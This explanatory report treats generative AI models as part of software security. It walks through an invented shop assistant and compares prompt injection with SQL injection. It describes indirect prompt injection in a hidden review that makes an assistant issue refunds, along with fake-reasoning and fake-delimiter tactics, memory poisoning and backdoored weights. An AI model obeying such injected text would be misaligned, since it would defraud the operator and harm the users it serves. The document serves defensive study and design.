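# Generative AI models as part of the security surface of software systems

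## Software security and generative models: the terms needed

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned from a large body of examples. Large language models (LLMs), the kind used in chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Developers have connected them to databases, mailboxes, web pages and payment systems, so that the software can carry out requests typed in ordinary language. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) dates that shift at Microsoft to February 2023, when the company released Bing Chat, a search assistant that uses a language model.

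Two groups test such software. Security testers look for ways to break in, steal data or stop a service. Model testers look for inputs that lead a model to produce something harmful or false. Both groups use the terms "vulnerability" and "red teaming", often with different meanings, so this report defines its terms first.

### Properties, vulnerabilities and attacks

Computer security protects three properties of information. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *CIA Triad* takes its definitions of them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy the information. Integrity also includes proof of who sent or did something. Availability means that people can reach and use the information reliably when they need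 it. A stranger who reads a customer's address breaks confidentiality, one who changes a price breaks integrity, and one who floods a server with requests until it stops answering breaks availability.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break one of these properties. NIST's *vulnerability* glossary page collects more than a dozen definitions, some of which cover only mistakes in software. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, defines the term more broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. It lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. The broader definition suits language models better because a model can do what its operator forbade even when the surrounding code contains no errors.

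Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines that term as all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. On an ordinary website, these would include the login form, the file upload and every address that accepts requests from other programs.

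Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of general types of weakness, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of particular vulnerabilities. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains CWE, describes a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page, each publicly disclosed vulnerability in the catalogue has one record. One CWE entry can therefore correspond to many CVE records.

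MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added to its list of software weaknesses in November 2024, covers products that build a language model's input from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the user's text from the developer's directions. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page, in a public vulnerability database, lists an example, CVE-2024-3303, in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. In several ranges of versions, starting with 16.0, an attacker could extract the contents of a private task entry by prompt injection, which uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. This was a failure of confidentiality, as it would have been if the attacker had guessed a password.

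### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) guidance on penetration testing calls it an error to use "vulnerability test" and "penetration test" interchangeably, as people often do. A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses, though a person may confirm the results. A penetration tester goes on to exploit the weaknesses, to learn how far an attacker could get and which data or business process would suffer. For example, if a scanner reports that a server runs an outdated program with a CVE record, the penetration tester would use that flaw to enter the server, perhaps find a stored password there, and try the password on the customer database. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single vulnerability would.

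Penetration testing needs permission and limits. In the standard method, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces from NIST's catalogue of security controls, all parties first agree on the rules of engagement: the targets, the methods, the conditions for stopping and the way to report. Testers then study the system with full knowledge of it, identify likely vulnerabilities, and find out which of them an attacker could exploit. CIS mentions acceptable hours and excluded types of attack as typical limits, and asks for a test at least once a year.

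Red-team exercises also exploit vulnerabilities, but their purpose, as CIS describes it, is to see how an organisation would hold up against a specific adversary, or a category of adversaries, whose habits the red team imitates. In NIST's *red team exercise* entry, the target is the organisation's mission or business processes, under realistic conditions. A red team might therefore aim to divert one supplier payment and ignore a dozen unrelated flaws, whereas a penetration tester with the same network in scope would want to report all of them.

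### How a language-model application works

A language model works on numbers. A component called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the procedure until the draw produces a token that marks the end. In the usual formula the probability of token i is

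p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the score of that token, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

Because the software draws at random, the same input can produce different outputs. Conventional code is usually more repeatable, so a single passing test proves less about a model than about conventional code. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, a single run will look clean 95% of the time, and twenty independent runs will all look clean about 36% of the time. MITRE advises running the same test case several times, and testing again whenever the model or its weights (the numbers set by training) change.

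A model's context is everything it receives for one response: the developer's instructions (often called the system prompt), the user's messages, the earlier conversation, and any documents or results the application adds. The application joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. Markers usually show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the parts different weight, but all of them reach the model as text through the same input.

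Some of that text comes from retrieval. The application searches a collection, such as a company's help pages or the web, for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context. The model can then answer from documents that were not in its training data. Practitioners call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The model's output is again only text, and the application decides what to do with it. It may display the text in a browser. It may also treat part of the text as a request for a tool. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or an email sender, that the application can run. The developer lists the available tools in the context, with their names and the values each one needs. The model produces structured text that names a tool and fills in the values, but it does not run the function itself. The application reads that text, runs the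 function with its own permissions, and adds the result to the context for the model's next response.

An agent is a model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to carry out a task. The steps just described repeat, and each result can influence which tool the model chooses next. Nobody sets the order of the steps in advance.

### Security and safety

Security is about an adversary breaking a protected property, while safety is about harm that the system causes, with or without an adversary. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine in reply to an honest question is a safety failure, although nobody attacked it. If a thief copies a list of email addresses and never uses it, security has failed even though it would be hard to identify anyone who was harmed.

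Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team at Microsoft had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, sort test results into the same two categories. They define safety more narrowly, as covering illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or material about self-harm. They describe each case by the system under test, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Penetration testing has no real equivalent of the ordinary user, because its testers imitate attackers.

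The same paper gives an example in which the two categories overlap. A scammer sends a user an email containing hidden text, which directs the user's AI assistant to put a malicious link in its summary of the email. When the user clicks the link, it installs malware or steals data. This is plainly a security failure, because an outsider with no access to the account has altered what its owner reads and may go on to steal from it. If only the hidden text changed, so that the summary contained abuse or encouragement to self-harm, the weakness would be the same, but Microsoft's scheme would record a safety impact. MITRE makes much the same point about CWE-1427, whose consequences depend on the system around the model and range from racial slurs to the execution of an attacker's code. Two testers could therefore file the same flaw in different places if one sorts by weakness and the other by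 impact.

Shared catalogues help them compare findings. MITRE ATT&CK covers the tactics and techniques that attackers use against computer systems, such as stealing credentials. MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use it for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. OWASP, a community organisation known for its ranking of web application risks, publishes two more lists. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) reissued in August, lists the most critical security risks to applications that use language models, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is in first place. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the main risks of agents. The 2026 LLM list includes data theft and poisoned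 training data, but also misinformation, which many people would call a safety problem.

### How "red teaming" reached AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early 19th century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. According to the paper, the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems, and commercial "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military also set up red teams to challenge the assumptions in its own plans, a much broader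 task than breaking into systems.

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional vulnerabilities and for inputs that fool older kinds of machine-learning models. The term became more widely known after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

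By then, the meaning of red teaming had changed. For language models, it commonly means that people converse with a model to bring out incorrect or harmful behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues object that this concentrates on flaws in single models and neglects the systems and organisations around them. Their objection applies to much current practice, but not all of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report many operations against whole applications, and warn that a team that ignores the databases and input filters around a model will probably miss important vulnerabilities. When a company announces that it has red-teamed a product, it may therefore mean that it simulated an intrusion or only that people spent a few hours questioning a chatbot.

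### An example: the shop assistant

The example from here on is an invented online shop that sells household goods and has a support assistant on its website. Customers type into a chat window, and their browsers display the replies. The shop's developers wrote the application behind the window. It holds their instructions to the model ("help customers with orders and returns, be polite, follow the refund policy"), assembles the context and sends it to a language model run by an outside company.

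The assistant has three tools. The first looks up orders in the shop's database, which stores names, addresses, purchases and payments. The application connects to that database through a single account that can read every customer's orders, so the application must restrict each customer to their own orders. The second tool fetches product pages from the shop's website, where suppliers write the descriptions and customers write the reviews. The third issues refunds through a payment service.

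In a typical exchange, a customer tells the assistant that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The application puts the developers' instructions, the list of tools and her message into the context. The model's first output is a request to look up her order. The application runs the query and adds the order's date, price and delivery address to the context. The model then requests the product page, which gives the return terms. Its third request is for a refund of £30, which the application passes to the payment service. Once the confirmation is in the context, the model produces a short reply, which the customer reads in her browser. The assistant counts as a simple agent because the model chose the tools and their order.

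Customers are its main users, but visitors without an account can also ask about products. The shop's support staff read the conversations on a separate web page and take over the difficult ones. The developers occasionally change the instructions.

The shop has all three security properties to protect. Customers' addresses and purchases should stay confidential, nobody should be able to tamper with orders or refunds, and the chat should keep working on the busiest day of the year. The shop also has a safety interest, because the assistant could cause harm without an attacker being involved. For example, if it told the customer that a cracked kettle was fine to use until the new one came, she could scald herself.

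## What a generative model adds to the attack surface

Attackers could target the invented shop's login page, its payment service and the web page where staff read complaints before it had an assistant, and they still can. The assistant adds new parts to attack and gives strangers a new way to reach some of the old ones. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that lists sorted by type of attack do not tell a designer where to put a defence. The survey instead sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack, an approach that also works for the shop.

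### The shop assistant, part by part

The interface is the chat window. An attacker could use the shop's old contact form to send a script that would run in a staff member's browser, or to flood the shop with messages, and the chat window allows both. It also passes the text to a program that acts on it, and visitors can use it without an account. Each message costs the shop money because model providers usually charge by the token, so someone who keeps the assistant busy all night can run up a large bill without slowing the website.

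Before the shop added the assistant, its closest equivalent to the code that assembles the context was the template that put a name and an order number into an email. A bug in either could send one customer another customer's order details. The assistant also introduces prompt injection, in which a customer's message can override the developers' instructions. Those instructions can also leak, since the model may repeat anything in its context.

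The model server is the program that runs the model and answers requests. An outside company operates the one the shop uses, so the shop mainly has to protect the key that identifies it as a paying customer, much as it protects its key to the payment service. A thief with the model server key could use the model at the shop's expense. The provider also receives customers' names and addresses, so an attacker could steal them from the provider as well as from the shop.

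In this case the provider keeps the model file, which holds the weights. If a shop downloaded a free model instead, the file might run an attacker's code when the shop's software loads it, which is a familiar kind of malware. Somebody might also have trained the weights to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and an ordinary virus scanner would not detect this backdoor. Chu cites a benchmark that covers eight strategies for planting one.

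The product pages are the shop's retrieval store. A hostile review there could always mislead shoppers or, if the site displayed it carelessly, run a script in their browsers. Now the assistant also fetches that review into its context, where the review can influence a conversation with a customer who never saw it. If the shop later built a searchable collection of internal documents, a permission error could let a customer read one of them by asking the assistant the right question.

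The assistant has no long-term memory, but the developers might well add one so that it can take account of a customer's earlier complaints. The old customer profile kept a name, an address and a few settings in separate fields, whereas a memory keeps sentences that the application puts back into the context in later conversations. An attacker who plants a false sentence, such as one saying that this customer may keep the goods after a refund, could profit from it weeks later. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted entries in agents' memories with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries. The rate of later harm may be well below that. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that unfold across several sessions, so it is hard to compare how well products resist them.

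The tools change the attack surface the most. Customers used to reach the order database only through a page whose code fixed the query and filled in their own account number. Only staff could issue refunds. Now the model fills in the order number and the refund amount, using a context that strangers can write in. If the application checks both values against the logged-in customer, the attacker gains little. If the only protection is a sentence telling the model to look up the customer's own orders, the attacker can influence requests made through an account that can read every order. Checking each call separately may still not be enough because, as Chu points out, permitted actions can cause harm in combination. For example, the assistant should be able to perform each of the separate steps of reading a review, looking up an order and writing an address into a reply.

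An ordinary website's logs mostly record which pages people requested and when. The assistant's logs contain whole conversations, with addresses, complaints and the results of every tool call, so they are much more valuable to a thief. Staff also read these conversations on the support page. Unless that page treats chat messages as plain text, a script hidden in one could run in a staff member's browser, an attack web developers have known about for decades.

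### Evidence from 295 security advisories

Much of this inventory consists of old problems in new places, and public vulnerability data point the same way. GitHub, a site where programmers share source code, maintains a database of security advisories. Each advisory names a vulnerable software package, the affected versions, the severity and, usually, one or more CWE types. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "embeddings". They found 295, which affected 133 packages and carried 99 different CWE types. These were the ten most frequent:

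| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | The program runs code that an attacker supplied | 24 |
| CWE-502 | The program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data | 22 |
| CWE-77 | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| CWE-78 | An attacker's text becomes part of an operating-system command | 19 |
| CWE-79 | An attacker's script runs in another user's browser | 19 |
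| CWE-22 | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| CWE-1333 | A badly designed search pattern takes extremely long to run | 14 |
| CWE-770 | The program sets no limit on the resources it hands out | 12 |
| CWE-400 | An attacker can use up memory or processing time | 11 |
| CWE-89 | An attacker's text becomes part of a database query | 11 |

Every weakness type in the table also occurs in software without a model. One of the CWE-502 cases was in vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, which a company running its own model might well use. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of code-level weakness. That seems right, but a count of CWE labels can only include weaknesses that already have a label. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, was about two months old when the study period began, and it did not reach the top ten.

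The researchers then drew 100 advisories at random from the packages with some connection to language models, to study how an attacker would reach each flaw. Two researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories of OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. Their agreement before discussion was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). Supply chain, meaning risks from third-party models, data, tools and software, applied to 44 of the 100 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more permissions or autonomy than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and unlimited consumption of resources each applied to 17. The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had more than one label.

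The choice of data probably explains part of the supply-chain share. GitHub's advisories cover packages that other developers build on, so a flaw in one is nearly always a supply-chain problem for someone. The overlaps between categories are more informative. Of the 18 advisories with prompt injection, ten also involved excessive agency, ten involved unsafe handling of the model's output, and seven involved both. In those seven, an attacker's text could influence the model, the application did not check the model's output, and a tool could act on it.

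An advisory has no field for any of this. Shifat and colleagues give the example of a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to text-analysis software. The advisory correctly lists the flaw as CWE-94 because it lets an attacker run code, but that label doesn't show that the attack goes through the templates the library uses to build its prompts. A company searching its software for flaws involving a language model would have to read the descriptions one by one, as the researchers did.

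The keyword search selected 133 packages, but 33 of them, with 35 of the advisories, turned out to have little to do with language models. The table above still includes them. The search also missed an unknown number of relevant advisories whose text used none of the keywords. The database also leaves out most finished applications. If someone found a serious flaw in the shop assistant, the developers would fix it on their own server, and no advisory would appear, because nobody else installs the shop's code. The study is therefore better evidence about the components used to build such applications than about the applications themselves.

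### Two flaws that need no weakness in the model

Microsoft's red team found one such flaw in a video-processing service that used generative AI. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video. That version allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to make network requests on their behalf. This helps the attacker because a server inside a company's network can often reach addresses closed to the public.

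The testers attacked through a playlist, a small text file that lists where a video program should fetch the pieces of a film. They scanned the services behind the application, crafted a malicious playlist, uploaded it and watched the responses for details of internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues write only that an attacker could "potentially" have reached those resources and gained higher privileges, so it is unclear how far the test went. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is arguably the better fix, since it also limits the damage from the next flaw of this kind.

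The other flaw let an eavesdropper learn what encrypted chatbot replies contained. Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the characters, but an encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant amount. If the constant is 100 bytes and an eavesdropper sees messages of 104, 105 and 103 bytes, the tokens had four, five and three characters. Some services instead sent the whole reply so far each time, so an eavesdropper had to subtract each length from the next to get the new token's length.

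Many different sentences can fit the same list of token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are almost 800,000 ways to complete the sentence. To narrow the choice, the researchers trained one language model to guess the first sentence of a reply from its token lengths, and a second to guess each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it. They trained both on sample replies from the chatbot under attack, which anyone can collect by using it.

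The paper reports in its summary that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. These figures call for some caution, because the attack succeeded on 54.5% of opening segments but only 38% of whole replies, and any reconstruction with a similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success. One such success turned "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function" into the same sentence about sleep patterns. On live traffic from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, success on the opening segment ranged from 18%, on a service that sent tokens in pairs, to 53%. Still, an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi could learn private information from an inexact reconstruction, such as that someone is asking about alcohol and their health.

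Bullwinkel and colleagues use this case to show that old risks persist, because the attack exploited no weakness in the model and only safer transmission could stop it. That is true of the leak itself, but the attack also relied on the chatbot's frequent use of stock phrases. When Weiss and colleagues trained the attack on general web text instead of the chatbot's own replies, success on opening segments fell to 5%.

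Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, responded by adding a random amount of padding to each message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, later tried a less ambitious attack on 28 models. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, without reconstructing any text. They then projected the results to a setting where about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. In that projection, the best classifier for 17 of the models could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. The projection goes well beyond the test data, as they acknowledge. OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after hearing of the attack. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect, but McDonald and Bar Or think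 this is probably enough to make current versions of the attack impractical.

### Downloaded models and packages

Developers rarely train a large model themselves. Many download one from Hugging Face, a public collection of more than a million models. For years, the usual format for model files was pickle, which Python programs use to save objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and the instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore take over the machine as it loads, before anyone types a prompt. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that used this method to steal credentials or give an outsider remote control.

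Safer formats exist, such as SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022 and which stores only the weights and cannot hold instructions. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that adoption was slow. In March 2025, 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, and 21% contained no other format. These figures are a year and a half old, so the share may have changed.

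Scanners for pickle files look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but researchers built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now by default refuses any function outside a short list of safe ones. This also blocks harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one model that would not load, and some library developers responded by switching the protection off. Kellas and colleagues instead worked out from each library's source code which functions its models need. Their tool stopped all 84 malicious models in their test set, but it also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

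The shop's provider handles the model files, but the shop still installs software packages. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Datadog Security Labs stresses that this was the real package, not a lookalike, so a developer who checked the name carefully would still have installed it.

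Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) how attackers got in through a security tool. The company's automated build system used a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to install. When attackers compromised Trivy, the build system apparently ran the bad version. The scanner could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases because all the build steps shared the environment that held them. The attackers could then upload their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The company presented this as its current understanding, with the investigation still open.

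FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 contained a malicious file that ran every time Python started on the machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, had not chosen to install that version, which came with a code editor plugin. An engineer noticed the malware because a bug made each copy start another until the machine crashed.

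Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The different time windows probably explain much of the gap between the download counts. Neither count is a number of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day. The bad releases spread quickly because many installations did not restrict which version they used. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version limit that excluded the bad releases.

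LiteLLM reports that customers who used its official server image were not affected, because that image pins the version of each component. PyPI recommends pinning versions, with a checksum for each file, and suggests that developers wait a few days before installing any new release. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

Models that write code add to the attack surface because they sometimes tell programmers to install packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names, put malware under it, and wait for programmers to install it. In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it had over 30,000 downloads in three months. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues found in 2025 that 19.7%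 of the packages that code-writing models recommended did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. As of July 2026, there was no public report of a real attack by this method.

### What is new in kind

The name "huggingface-cli" came out of those models' training, not from code a programmer wrote, so a reviewer who read every line of the surrounding software would not have found it. This is the first difference from ordinary software. The developers of FFmpeg could find and change the faulty code, but the developer of a model can only train it further or put checks around it, and then test whether the behaviour has become rarer.

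Because a model's choice of tokens is random, a single passing test is weak evidence, and attackers can repeat a trick that rarely works until it succeeds. A shop that blocks repeated password guesses may not limit how many times someone can ask its chatbot about refunds.

Most importantly, a generative model lets an attacker steer software with input that the software is supposed to accept. A correct program could refuse the malicious content in a playlist or pickle file, but an assistant is meant to respond to the English sentences in a customer's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that any private information in the input can appear in that output.

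Customers have always been able to talk a sympathetic clerk into a refund, so shops usually limit what a clerk can approve without a manager. A limit on the refund tool would work in much the same way. But an attacker can try the assistant thousands of times overnight, whereas a clerk would probably become suspicious by the tenth attempt. Whatever works may also work at every other shop that uses the same model, while a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

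## Prompt injection and its difference from SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that developers can prevent with a small change to their code. In both attacks, a program combines its own instructions with untrusted text, and part of that text acts as an instruction. The comparison helps explain what can go wrong with the shop assistant, but it can also lead readers to expect a similar fix for language models, which nobody has found.

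### SQL injection and parameterised queries

SQL is the language in which most applications send commands to a database. To find a customer's orders, the shop's website might send this query:

`SELECT date, total FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. A careless developer would build the query by pasting the visitor's input between them. This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. It would probably return an error. An attacker puts valid SQL after the apostrophe. This can be, for example, an alternative condition that is true for every row, which makes the database return every customer's orders.

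A parameterised query prevents this. The application first sends the command with a placeholder in it:

`SELECT date, total FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database first uses this to work out the structure of the command, which consists of the table to read, the columns to return, and one comparison whose value is not yet filled in. It then binds the visitor's text to the placeholder. Because the structure can no longer change, an apostrophe is just a character in a name. If an attacker submits the text that worked before, the database looks for a customer with that entire text as a surname and finds no match.

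Placeholders can stand only for values, so a developer who pastes a visitor's text into a query as a table name is still exposed to SQL injection. Parameterisation also no longer guarantees protection if a language model writes the whole query, because an attacker may then influence the query's structure. But a properly parameterised query doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so new tricks with apostrophes don't work against it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

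### Why a language model has no equivalent step

A language model never fixes the command before it reads the data. The developers' instructions, the customer's message and the product page reach it together, and all of them affect the probability of each next token:

p(next token | instructions, message, page).

Changing anything to the right of the bar can change the result. The product page helps determine the command, unlike the visitor's text in the parameterised query, which fills a slot in a finished command.

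Role markers, the tokens that separate these parts, don't solve the problem. An application can stop outsiders from inserting real markers, and models are trained to prioritize the developers' text, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. But markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate. They only change how likely each continuation is, and nothing inside the model enforces the separation.

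Attackers take advantage of this by imitating the markers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which people hid instructions in content that agents would read. The most successful tactic overall, which worked in 4.3% of cases, was to insert fake reasoning written as if the model had already decided to comply. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also relatively susceptible to fake syntax and delimiters.

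A stricter separation would also make models less useful, because people often want a model to act on instructions it finds. A product page may include an instruction to return cracked kettles in the original box, and a good assistant would pass that on. Developers therefore can't train the model to disregard every instruction outside their own text. The model has to distinguish appropriate instructions from inappropriate ones, and an attacker can try to make it misclassify them.

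### An instruction in a product page

Suppose a rival of the kettle's manufacturer posts a review on the shop's website. Most of it is ordinary praise, but one paragraph imitates a notice from the shop's returns department. In it, the rival says that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle and that assistants should refund anyone who asks about it but not mention the recall. If the shop lets reviewers format their text, the rival can hide this paragraph from shoppers by making it white on a white background, but the tool that fetches the page will still collect it.

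A customer then asks the assistant how to remove limescale from her kettle. The model requests the product page to look for cleaning advice, and the application adds the page, including the review, to the context. The model's next tokens could begin an answer about limescale or a request to look up her order. The developers' instructions, her question and the model's training all make the answer more likely, but the fake notice makes the lookup more likely.

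If the software happens to sample the tokens of a lookup request, the application runs the lookup and adds the customer's order to the context. The model is then likely to request a refund, because the context contains a recall notice and an order for the recalled kettle, and shows that the assistant has begun to deal with the recall. The model requests a refund of £30, the application passes the request to the payment service, and the customer reads a reply about vinegar.

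The conventional software worked as designed. The website displayed a review, the order lookup may have used a parameterised query, and the refund went to a real customer for a real order. The refund tool could have prevented the loss by requiring the customer to confirm the return on a separate page. Without such a check, the shop depends on the model to ignore the notice every time. If the model follows the notice once in 200 readings, and customers ask about the kettle 1,000 times a month, the shop loses about £150 a month to one review.

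Other attackers might only want to change what the assistant writes. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) mentions people who use hidden instructions to get past automated checks on advertisements, influence hiring decisions or suppress negative reviews. A supplier could try to suppress negative reviews by adding an instruction to its own product description.

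### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The kettle review is an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in content the model reads. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a customer might claim to be a developer testing the refund tool and say that the usual limit does not apply. The attacker is then the user, and the shop can at least block the account. In an indirect injection, the user is often a victim and may never see the injected text.

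A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something it would normally refuse. A customer who persuades the assistant to write racist abuse has jailbroken it, even if no tool runs and no third party is involved. The kettle refund involves no jailbreak, since the assistant is supposed to issue refunds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against requests like this, which are harmful only because of who made them. A prompt injection may also require a jailbreak if the hidden instruction asks for something the model would normally refuse.

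In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI as "command injection". That same month, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name that September. In early demonstrations, users entered the instructions directly. For example, someone would ask a translation service to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else, and the service would follow that instruction. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, showed that attackers could place the instructions in outside content without using the application themselves.

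Indirect injection has often worked better than direct injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier public competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attempts to make agents reveal confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when indirect and 7.8% when direct. The gap remains in at least one current model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol model a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. A database that separated values from commands in only 97% of queries would be unacceptable.

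### Two forecasts

According to David C, SQL injection and several other famous kinds of attack make a system execute data as instructions, and the lasting repairs enforce a separation between the two. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that methods such as filtering suspicious text, marking outside content as data and training the model to prefer its developers' instructions can reduce the risk, but that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

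David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The shop's application fits this description because it can issue refunds and a reviewer cannot. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who authorized each request. A language model cannot reliably identify whose request it is acting on, so David C advises developers to use conventional code to limit what the system can do. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may have to do without a language model for that task.

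One rule he recommends is that a model should have no more privileges than the least trusted person whose text it is processing. Once the assistant had read a customer review, it would lose the refund tool, because a reviewer cannot issue refunds. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do. In the shop, the rule would block even the legitimate refund for a cracked kettle, because the assistant reads the product page first to find the return terms. To allow that refund, the developers would have to store the terms separately from anything suppliers and customers write.

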